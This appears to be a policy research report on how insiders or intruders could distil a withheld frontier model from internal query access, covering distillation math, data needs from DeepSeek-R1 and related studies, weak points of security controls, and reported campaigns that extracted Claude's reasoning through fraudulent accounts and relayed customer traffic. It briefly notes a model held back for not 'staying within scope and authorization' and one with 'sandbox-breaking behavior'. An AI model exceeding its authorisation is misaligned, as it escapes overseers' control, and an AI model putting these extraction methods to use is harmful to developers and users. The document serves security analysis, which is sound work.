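# Distilling a withheld frontier model through internal query access

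## Copying a model from its answers

A company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, may withhold its strongest one from the public. It lets only a few people access the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. But the company also wants to use the model, so hundreds of employees and contractors, and thousands of automated programs, may query it all day and keep the answers.

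Those answers can train another model. AI researchers call this distillation, and they call the model that gives the answers the teacher and the model trained on them the student. If an employee, or an outsider with an employee's login, copied enough answers out of the company, they might be able to give a student much of the guarded model's ability without opening its weights file.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented an insider distilling a model that its developer had withheld from the public. The evidence comes from training experiments, outsiders' distillation of public models, other kinds of breaches, and developers' disclosures about their own internal use and security. How far this evidence applies to an insider must be inferred, and that depends first on how distillation works.

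### How a student learns from a teacher

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about four characters of English. Given a prompt and the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token at random, weighted roughly by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Anyone with the model's weights can run this whole process, but someone who can only send queries usually sees only the chosen tokens.

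The richer form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Write P(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some point in a text, and Q(v) for the student's. The loss at that point, the number that training pushes down, is

L(match) = − Σ P(v) log Q(v)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss for a whole text adds up the losses at all its positions. It is smallest when Q equals P. In this simple form the method needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, and a student with the same vocabulary.

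The other form needs only text. The student trains to reproduce what the teacher wrote, and the loss at each point is

L(text) = − log Q(w)

where w is the token that the teacher actually produced. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (further training in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs), with the teacher supplying the examples.

A toy example shows how close the two are. The prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, while the untrained student gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. With natural logarithms, L(match) is 0.74, and it would fall to 0.38 if the student matched the teacher exactly. A student that sees only text will usually see "Canberra", for a loss of 0.69, occasionally "Sydney" (0.92), and rarely "Melbourne" (2.30). The average of these losses,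 weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, is also 0.74.

Fine-tuning on text has the same target on average as training on the teacher's probabilities, as long as the text is sampled directly from those probabilities, but the information is noisier. A distiller who lacks the probabilities therefore learns less efficiently, and can partly compensate with more text.

Developers routinely distil their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this authorised distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026) and notes that it can use the teacher's internal probabilities or activations. Adversarial distillation is done without the permission of the teacher's developer. According to the Forum, it often involves covert or indirect access, and the distiller has only the teacher's outputs to work with.

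An insider fits neither description neatly. He has no permission to distil the model, but he may have a tool that returns probabilities or the full reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its answer. Outside users usually see only a summary of that trace.

The Forum describes methods beyond collecting prompts and answers. A distiller can ask the teacher to critique a chain of reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades. A distiller can also train a third model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, then optimise the student until the third model can no longer tell them apart. These methods all have innocent uses, so misuse is hard to detect even among outside customers. Detection is probably harder inside a laboratory, where many people's jobs include asking a model to grade and criticise other models' work.

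### What a near-copy requires

Such an operation would aim to produce a near-copy, a student model that performs almost as well as the teacher on the tasks its trainer cares about, even if its weights differ. This would require enough of the teacher's outputs, a capable base model, the computing power to train it, and a way to get the outputs out. The Forum says a student's quality depends partly on the number of outputs and the available compute, but gives no figures for either.

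This section assumes a reference corpus of 5 billion tokens, or 800,000 samples of about 6,250 tokens each. The number of samples follows the set that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used to train students of its R1 model, but the corpus size is not a measured threshold. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives a list price of 40 dollars per million output tokens for Anthropic's current top models. At that price, the outputs would cost about 200,000 dollars, before any charge for the prompts. If an insider ran the queries, the employer would pay the bill.

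An insider usually lacks the means to train a model on the withheld model's answers. A freely downloadable model could serve as the base, but the training still takes many processors and people who know how to use them. A rival laboratory or a state has both, and may already own a base model not far behind the teacher. The worry is therefore that an insider with access will work with an outside group that has the compute. States and companies have long obtained such access by bribing or extorting employees, or by getting their own candidates hired.

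Removing the outputs looks like the easy part. Five billion tokens at four characters each come to about 20 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on a phone even before compression. Frontier weights, by comparison, run to terabytes. Someone querying from outside through a stolen login can skip this step, because the answers arrive on their own machine.

### Stolen weights and distilled copies

RAND, an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights, in nine categories. Most are familiar from ordinary espionage and hacking. Two of the AI-specific attacks require only queries. Model extraction infers the actual weights from many answers, while model distillation trains a new model to mimic the original without recovering its weights.

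The experts' views on extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers had already recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through the normal public interface, but nobody had shown the same for a whole frontier model. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, discussed the main objection in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The objection is that nobody can infer 10 trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of output.

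Nevo then reduced the 10 trillion bits to roughly 300 billion, because models work reasonably well with a quarter of the bits per weight and an attacker might settle for one of eight specialised parts. The reference corpus holds about 160 billion bits of raw text, so on these rough figures it could not determine even the reduced weights. The counting argument is much weaker against distillation, because the student starts from a base model that already has most of the general ability, and any weights that produce similar behaviour will do.

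An attack's inclusion on RAND's 2024 list does not prove that anyone had carried it out. RAND included several AI-specific attacks because most of the experts who commented judged them nascent but likely, though the experts agreed that their feasibility was very uncertain. Its examples for distillation are a Microsoft testing tool and a study of commercial machine-learning services, neither of which is close to copying a frontier model through internal access. Anthropic now says outsiders are illicitly distilling its models on an industrial scale, according to Help Net Security.

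Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those that nobody would have thought to prompt for. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which RAND estimated in 2024 at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the same estimates, running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief may still have to work out the model's architecture, but the developer can't monitor how the stolen copy is used, and the thief can fine-tune away its trained refusals.

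Someone who distills a model has to pay for training, and the copy captures only what the prompts drew out of the original, usually at lower quality. Nevo thought it broadly reasonable to discount distillation for these reasons but warned against overconfidence, because researchers sometimes use teacher-student training to improve results.

Distillation also has advantages over stealing the weights. The student can be smaller than the teacher, which makes it cheaper to run. It can also be a model that the buyer already owns and knows how to operate, so there is no unfamiliar architecture to reconstruct. A buyer who wants one ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, can collect outputs for that alone. The Forum also warns that students distilled for coding keep strong coding abilities but pick up little, if any, of the teacher's safety training. This is only a limited advantage,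 because someone who steals the weights can easily remove the safety training.

### Which models are withheld, and from whom

A withheld model is one that its developer runs but does not offer to the public, though a few partners may have access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a clear example in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, calls it the company's most capable model to date, and AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists it as available "only as a gated research preview", with priority for defensive cybersecurity.

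In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with capabilities similar to the Preview's, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the Preview as deprecated since 9 June. Its successors come in pairs. Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2, for everyone, share one underlying model. When Fable's filters block a request on cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model answers instead.

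An outside distiller can therefore query the underlying model on mathematics, but gets the weaker teacher on writing exploits. Anthropic is withholding access to certain abilities more than a separate model, and it is giving more people that access. On 30 November it announced access for verified American public-sector security teams in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

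Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November. GPT-6.1 counts as a withheld model only if OpenAI still runs it, and Bloomberg did not report whether it does.

In the other, cleaner example, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system with a proof about the equations of fluid motion. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that its agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, reached the result about 88 hours after the first one started. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) reports that in October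 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model that was still unreleased at the end of that month.

### Insiders, intruders and the open query window

Insiders and intruders could both misuse internal queries. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the developer gave him. An intruder is an outsider who uses someone else's access, and he can get in through trusted access, as in the breach of Claude Mythos Preview. Developers log queries under an identity, which is a person's account or a credential issued to a tool or agent. An insider's queries are logged under his own name among his real work, while an intruder's are logged under the name of someone else, who may notice queries he didn't make.

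Either would probably meet less resistance than an outside customer. Anthropic reported that the techniques now in Fable 5.2 cut the data that outside distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, according to Help Net Security, but that is the company's own figure. Nevo pointed out in 2024 that someone on the company network could query a model "a lot more, a lot faster, and maybe with a lot less monitoring". He was talking about extraction, but the remark applies just as well to distillation.

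The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Nevo's illustration was 50 employees with access to the weights, each of whom the chief executive trusts with 98 percent confidence. The chance that at least one of them leaks is still almost two in three. The chance is about the same for 500 people with query access, even if the confidence in each is 99.8 percent. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats people as independent, but many more people need to query a model than need to read its weights.

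The standard remedy for weight theft also doesn't restrict queries. Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the laboratories he thought most serious about security. He advised cutting that number and moving everyone else to hardened interfaces that let them use the weights without reading them. His classic example of a safe interface is one for asking the model questions. This is good advice for protecting the weights, but everyone moved to such an interface can still query the model.

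For staff who must run their own code on the weights, he suggested capping the output at about 100 bits per second. With the same cap on ordinary answers, collecting the reference corpus through a single connection would take about 50 years, but the model would also slow to about three tokens per second, which few researchers would put up with.

Confidential computing also leaves a model open to being copied from its answers. It keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected chip that runs only approved code, and experts across the industry were enthusiastic about it when RAND asked them. But the approved code includes answering queries, so Nevo listed distillation among the attacks that confidential computing does not address. An enclave, a sealed part of a data centre that holds the weights and limits what may leave, can protect against distillation only to the extent that it also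 limits the model's answers.

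## DeepSeek-R1 and its students: how many outputs a copy needs

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six smaller student models trained on its outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training set, base models and results in enough detail to estimate how many outputs a good copy needs. DeepSeek was openly distilling its own model and had the full reasoning traces, so the results show what training on a teacher's outputs can achieve under good conditions. We can only infer from them how an insider working in secret would fare.

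### How DeepSeek made the training set

R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek built it in stages from a base model called V3-Base. It first fine-tuned the base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Then it applied reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones. The intermediate model from this second stage generated most of the training set.

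DeepSeek gave the intermediate model a large collection of problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, sampled several answers to each, and kept only the correct ones. It checked many answers with simple rules, such as whether a program passed its tests, and used an older DeepSeek model to compare others with a known solution. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 samples. Another 200,000 or so samples, covering writing, translation, factual questions and some software engineering, came largely from the older model's training data and methods.

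The finished set has 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. The students trained mostly on worked mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, which make up three quarters of the samples and 92 percent of the tokens. Their share of the tokens is higher because the general samples average only about 1,400 tokens.

Making the set took about 5,000 hours of processor time, which DeepSeek priced at $10,000. The 512 processors it used to train R1 could have done the work in under ten hours. A current frontier model probably costs more to run, but this much extra use would still be a small part of a large laboratory's computing bill.

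### The students' scores

DeepSeek fine-tuned six freely downloadable models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the whole set for two or three passes. It did not follow this with reinforcement learning, though it expected that doing so would improve the students substantially. For comparison, it trained one of the same base models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

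The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over many attempts. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of generally easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond tests science at doctoral level, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
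|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student on Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student on Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student on Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
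| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about 5 percent of R1's parameters but scores within about seven points of R1 on AIME. It also beats the version trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. At 512 attempts per step, the reinforcement learning run used more than five million attempts at problems, while the student was trained on 800,000 finished answers. The gap in scores is large, though the comparison is imperfect because the two runs used different data.

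DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A group that copies a withheld model would therefore probably come close to matching it, but would have to do its own work to surpass it.

### A student as large as its teacher

All six students are much smaller than R1, so their scores can't show how close an equal-sized student would get. A later step in R1's own training is better evidence. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 samples, most of which came from an intermediate model of the same size, built on the same base. This works just like distillation into an equal-sized student, although DeepSeek presents it as one stage of building R1.

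The student matched its teacher, the intermediate model, scoring 78.1 against 74.0 on AIME, 71.2 against 70.7 on GPQA Diamond, 64.6 against 63.5 on LiveCodeBench, and 95.4 against 95.9 on MATH-500. A student can overtake its teacher because it trains only on the answers that the teacher got right. The student also scored 44.8 against 25.6 on Aider, a test of editing code, which DeepSeek attributes partly to the added software engineering data.

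This is the paper's best evidence that someone could make a near-copy of a model from its outputs. It is also a very favourable case, because the student started from the teacher's own base model, which an outside buyer of stolen transcripts wouldn't have. A rival laboratory with a base model almost as good might come fairly close. A buyer with only a small downloadable model should expect results closer to the scores in the table. DeepSeek did not test the cases in between.

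### From DeepSeek's set to the reference corpus

Multiplying 804,745 samples by 5,355 tokens gives about 4.3 billion tokens. The reference corpus is rounded up to 5 billion tokens, or 800,000 samples of 6,250 tokens each. That sample length is close to the average for DeepSeek's mathematics samples (6,094 tokens).

Both figures count only the samples DeepSeek kept, and it did not publish how many it discarded. If half of the attempts at reasoning problems failed, and the failures were as long as the successes, the models would have written about 8.4 billion tokens to produce the 4.3 billion. An insider who filtered as strictly would have to make many more queries than there are samples in the final corpus.

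The total also depends on sample length. An answer to an ordinary question may be short, while an agent's record of a long task may run to tens of thousands of tokens. The costs below use the same list price as before, 40 dollars per million output tokens.

| Average tokens per sample | Total for 800,000 samples | Plain text | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.6 billion | 6.4 gigabytes | $64,000 |
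| 6,250 | 5 billion | 20 gigabytes | $200,000 |
| 20,000 | 16 billion | 64 gigabytes | $640,000 |

A distiller probably wouldn't need 800,000 of the longest transcripts, since each contains many decisions to learn from. Five billion tokens would hold 250,000 of them. The last row also probably overstates the teacher's output and its cost, because much of an agent's transcript is text that its tools returned and the teacher only read.

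### What a thousand examples can do

Other researchers got surprisingly good results with much less data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, answer them. They removed badly formatted samples and most of the questions that a Qwen model could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 samples across 50 subjects, favoring long reasoning traces.

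Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these samples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and to 56.7 when the researchers forced it to reason longer. They measured the teacher at 60.0. Training on all 59,000 samples gave 53.3, one more problem solved on the 30-problem exam than with the selected samples. A thousand samples chosen at random gave 36.7. Selection mattered more than the correctness of the answers, since the researchers' grader judged only 53.6 percent of the chosen answers correct.

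*LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) reached 57.1 on AIME by fine-tuning the same base model on 817 samples. The team chose the problems from tens of millions of candidates and took the solutions from human experts and several models, including R1. They measured the base model at 16.5 before fine-tuning, while the s1 team measured it at 26.7 on the same exam, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

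In a side experiment that allows a closer comparison with DeepSeek's students, they fine-tuned the model on R1's answers to just 500 problems from past AIME exams, and it scored 51.5. Training on a public set of 114,000 R1 answers gave 50.2, and training on DeepSeek's own 800,000 samples gave 72.6, though with a slightly different version of the base model. So 500 well-chosen answers, on problems very like the test, produced more than half of the total improvement, and the last 20 points or so took a far larger set.

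The usual explanation is that the base model already had the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that a base model sees a great deal of worked reasoning in the trillions of tokens used for pretraining, and that fine-tuning only activates what it has learned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates this hypothesis as a finding revealed by the 1,000 examples.

Ye and colleagues tested this idea by training Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 samples. Qwen1.5-32B is an older model with the same architecture and size, but its original training data in mathematics and programming was poorer. It scored 10.0 on AIME, against 57.1 for the newer model. This shows that the base model matters a great deal. It doesn't prove that the newer base already had the ability, because a better base might also learn new things faster.

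DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiment adds some support. The Qwen base reached 47.0 on AIME by practising without a teacher, while the small-data students, trained from a closely related base, scored between 50 and 57. A few hundred examples seem to teach the base roughly what it could have learned by itself over millions of attempts. If so, stealing a small set of transcripts would save a buyer time and computing power but would not supply abilities far beyond those of the buyer's own model, and those abilities may be the reason for withholding the teacher.

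### Limits on what students learn

Researchers had good reason to doubt distillation before R1. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The students picked up its style and followed instructions better, so human raters had trouble telling them from the original. But the students improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. The paper concluded that building better base models was a better way to improve open models than imitation.

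The R1 students' results overturned the part of the older warning about coding and problem solving. These students started from much stronger base models and were trained on long reasoning traces with checked answers. The warning still applies when a copy is judged by how it sounds, because a student can sound like its teacher long before it can do the same work.

Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a general rule. Their formula predicts the student's cross-entropy, which is the average over many texts of the text loss defined in the previous section. It has the form

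L(student) = f(N, D, L(teacher))

where N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on during distillation, and L(teacher) is the teacher's own cross-entropy. Lower values are better. More parameters and more tokens help, but a better teacher helps only up to a point. If the teacher is too far ahead, a weak student can end up worse than it would have with a weaker teacher.

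Researchers call this the capacity gap. It can come from a difference in style as well as size, for example when a small model is trained on very long reasoning. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), earlier studies had also found the gap in training on written reasoning, but nobody had examined how much it matters in realistic use. The R1 students show little sign of it, since even the smallest improved a lot.

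Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation can't beat ordinary training when both have enough data or computing power. It is worth doing when the student's training budget is below a threshold that depends on the student's size, and when the teacher already exists or has other uses. Someone copying a withheld model always meets the second condition, because the developer has already paid for the teacher. The first condition suggests that a group short of computing power would gain the most, while a well-funded rival would mainly save time. The exact thresholds don't apply here, because the law describes students trained from scratch on the teacher's probabilities, whereas a thief would probably fine-tune an already trained model on text.

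### Long agent tasks

Most of R1's training samples are single questions with single answers. The current worry is about agents, and the students lag much further behind on the long tasks that agents perform.

*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained students on transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The teacher completed 89.3 percent of tasks on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday applications for a user, and 88.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes faults in real software. The best student with 32 billion parameters rose from 11.5 to 59.1 percent on AppWorld and from 5.8 to 35.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The best with 4 billion parameters reached 48.2 and 27.8 percent.

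The students trained on small datasets, with 270 transcripts for AppWorld and 2,970 for software (the successful ones out of 4,000). The larger student closed about 60 percent of its gap to the teacher on AppWorld but only 36 percent on software. These experiments used only what OpenAI's public interface returns, so an insider who could see full reasoning traces might do better.

A stronger agent can also be a worse teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares students trained on 8,100 successful transcripts from each of four models, all working on the same command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was by far the best of the four on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.4 percent, but its student with 32 billion parameters scored only 15.5 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3 percent, and its student scored 20.6 percent.

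The researchers think the difference comes from how much of the work is visible. Claude solved the tasks in fewer than four turns on average, while DeepSeek's model took more than seven and kept inspecting files before changing them. When the researchers stopped the student from learning these inspection steps, its score fell from 20.6 to 13.8 percent, but this also removed a lot of training material. In a fairer test that hid equal numbers of turns, the student scored 17.2 percent with the relevant inspections hidden and 19.1 percent with random turns hidden. The inspections seem to help, but they probably explain only part of the difference.

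More data also helped. The best student reached 24.3 percent with 15,300 transcripts, still far below any of the teachers. These results suggest that a few thousand stolen agent transcripts would improve a weak model but leave it far less capable than the teacher. The students were small models, though, and a rival laboratory's own model could be much more capable to begin with.

### Why lasting access is worth more than a saved batch

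A saved transcript contains only the situations the teacher got into. A student working alone will make mistakes the teacher would have avoided, and it has no example of what to do next. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) calls this problem by its usual name, exposure bias. It matters most on long tasks, where one bad step can spoil everything after it.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the teacher respond to the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, and at each point the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far. Training moves the student towards those probabilities. Then the improved student tries again, and the process repeats. In the notation of the previous section, where P is the teacher's probability and Q the student's, a standard loss at each point is

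L(on-policy) = Σ Q(v) log [Q(v) / P(v)]

which is zero when the two agree. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same loss, summed over a whole answer, and a cheaper version that checks only the token the student actually chose.

In the earlier example, the teacher gave Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the student gave them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, for a loss of 0.51. The bigger benefit comes one token later, because the student will write "The capital of Australia is Sydney" 40 percent of the time, and it can then learn from the teacher how to recover. That mistake would appear only 8 percent of the time in a saved batch of the teacher's answers.

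This is easier with access to the teacher's probabilities, which some internal tools may provide. But *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) also describes a version in which the teacher gives its own next action at each step of the student's attempt, which in principle requires only the teacher's ordinary answers.

The student's mistakes change as it improves, so earlier corrections gradually lose their value. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that developers can filter, rebalance and reuse saved transcripts, but that attention is shifting to guidance on situations the student itself reaches. Saved data is still useful early in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a later distillation stage converged faster after initial training on shared demonstrations.

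A thief who loses access to the teacher model can partly replace it in two ways. If a computer can check the answers, the thief can use reinforcement learning instead. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes self-distillation, where a model that can see a demonstration or other extra information corrects attempts it made without it. Self-distillation still takes resources, and the model has to be a good enough judge of its own work. Lasting access is therefore probably most useful for tasks with no automatic check, such as deciding which research idea to pursue. Cutting off an insider's login would stop the teacher's corrections, but the thief would still have any transcripts already taken.

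### What transfers cheaply and what nobody has measured

Competition mathematics is the clearest case of a skill that transfers with few outputs, provided that the base model is strong. Programming problems with automatic tests also transfer well, though DeepSeek used more than 200,000 samples for them. Style and instruction-following needed few outputs even in 2023.

Factual knowledge is harder to copy. Even DeepSeek's equal-sized student scored 24.9 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with its teacher's 28.2. A training set can contain only so many facts, and one made mostly of mathematics contains few. The student's size may matter too. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) made students of different widths from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The students exceeded the teacher's average score on nine tests at about two thirds of its width, but matched it on MMLU, a broad exam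 of general knowledge, only near full width. The paper calls this result suggestive. Its students also began from a compressed version of the teacher's weights, which someone with only outputs would not have.

Reliability over a series of tasks seems to be another weak point. AppWorld groups its tasks in threes, and Kopiczko and colleagues also measured how often a model completed all three. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 82.1 percent of the time, and the best student with 32 billion parameters 33.9 percent. The student had about two thirds of the teacher's score on single tasks, but only two fifths on whole groups. A buyer who wants an agent to work unattended would care more about the score on whole groups.

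None of these experiments combines a current frontier teacher, billions of tokens with full reasoning traces, and a student of nearly the same size. DeepSeek had the tokens and the large student, but its teacher, R1, solved only 49.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The 2026 experiments used much stronger teachers, but small students and at most about 15,000 transcripts. None of them measured how well a student learns to find new software vulnerabilities or prove new theorems, the kinds of ability developers have recently withheld. The reference corpus of 5 billion tokens may be far more than a buyer needs to copy one narrow skill, but too little to copy a current frontier model broadly.

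## The distillation campaigns against public models, 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek trained the student models it published on answers from its own model. Since early 2025, American developers and officials have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of also training on answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, allegedly collected against the developers' terms and often through false accounts. These campaigns show what well-funded laboratories choose to collect when they want to copy a competitor, and how the competitor finds out. They are not direct evidence about withheld models, because the public could use all of the models involved.

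### From suspicion to counts

The dispute began with DeepSeek's R1 model. At the end of January 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the White House's AI adviser had accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's model to train a competing one. In February 2026, Google disclosed a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee that Chinese developers were getting around its access restrictions through "third-party routers" and unauthorised resellers. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, also described a move from collecting reasoning alone to longer pipelines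 that clean the data and train on preferences.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and gave separate totals for each laboratory. In April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

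Three more accounts appeared in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven laboratories and gave much larger totals. OpenAI described a campaign against its own models. The NSA, CISA and FBI, which deal with espionage and cyber defence in the United States, issued a joint advisory on the campaigns, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026).

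The table gives the minimum counts Anthropic published for six of the seven laboratories. The seventh, SenseTime, trained on transcripts it bought from data vendors.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not covered | 151 million, May to July | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | coding by agents, tool use |
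| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | reasoning, grading |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not covered | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | reasoning, data cleaning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | not covered | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | coding sessions, grading |

Most of these totals are far above the 800,000 samples in the reference corpus. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have made 800,000 in under seven hours. But a sample of one long task can take dozens of exchanges, because an agent usually sends a new request at each step. If each task took 50, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about three million tasks, still nearly four times the reference corpus. Anthropic does not report how many tokens the exchanges contained or how many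 of them the laboratories used for training.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy group SCSP, points out that such counts are allegations by the providers that nobody has independently verified. The accusers also have interests at stake. American developers compete with Chinese models that are cheap or free, and the White House made its accusation ahead of a presidential visit to Beijing. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's AI progress, and Anthropic's February post uses the campaigns to argue for those restrictions.

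### What the distillers collected

The laboratories wanted reasoning above all, and they tried to get more than the usual summary of it. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gives a reconstruction rather than the original trace. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then turned the results into fine-tuning data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Another laboratory, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

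Several laboratories also had Claude grade answers. DeepSeek gave Claude scoring criteria and used its grades as the reward for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi and Zhipu had Claude judge outputs too, and Zhipu sent 770,609 exchanges in ten days to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Grading a student model's new attempts requires continuing access to the teacher, so DeepSeek's use of Claude is some evidence that such access has practical value.

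When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A laboratory that reacts this fast to a better public model would presumably want a stronger withheld one even more, but as of its September report, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. This is weak evidence about whether insiders have tried, because Anthropic was describing campaigns that came through the public side of its business.

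A distiller also needs good questions, and some laboratories got them from their own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic, most of them to Claude Opus, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, Moonshot's own model. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model, then replayed their saved sessions through Claude to make training data.

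Anthropic says that the customer requests Moonshot relayed included live credentials from several major Chinese companies, and surveillance data uploaded by a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from sellers who had saved them from people using Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect users' conversations with those models. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that purchases of logs from legitimate accounts are hard to stop.

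A developer's own archive of internal conversations would be at least as attractive to such a buyer. It would pair real tasks from skilled staff with the strongest model's answers, and someone who copied it would not need to query the model. This is an inference from the trade in outside transcripts, since none of the reported campaigns reached an internal archive.

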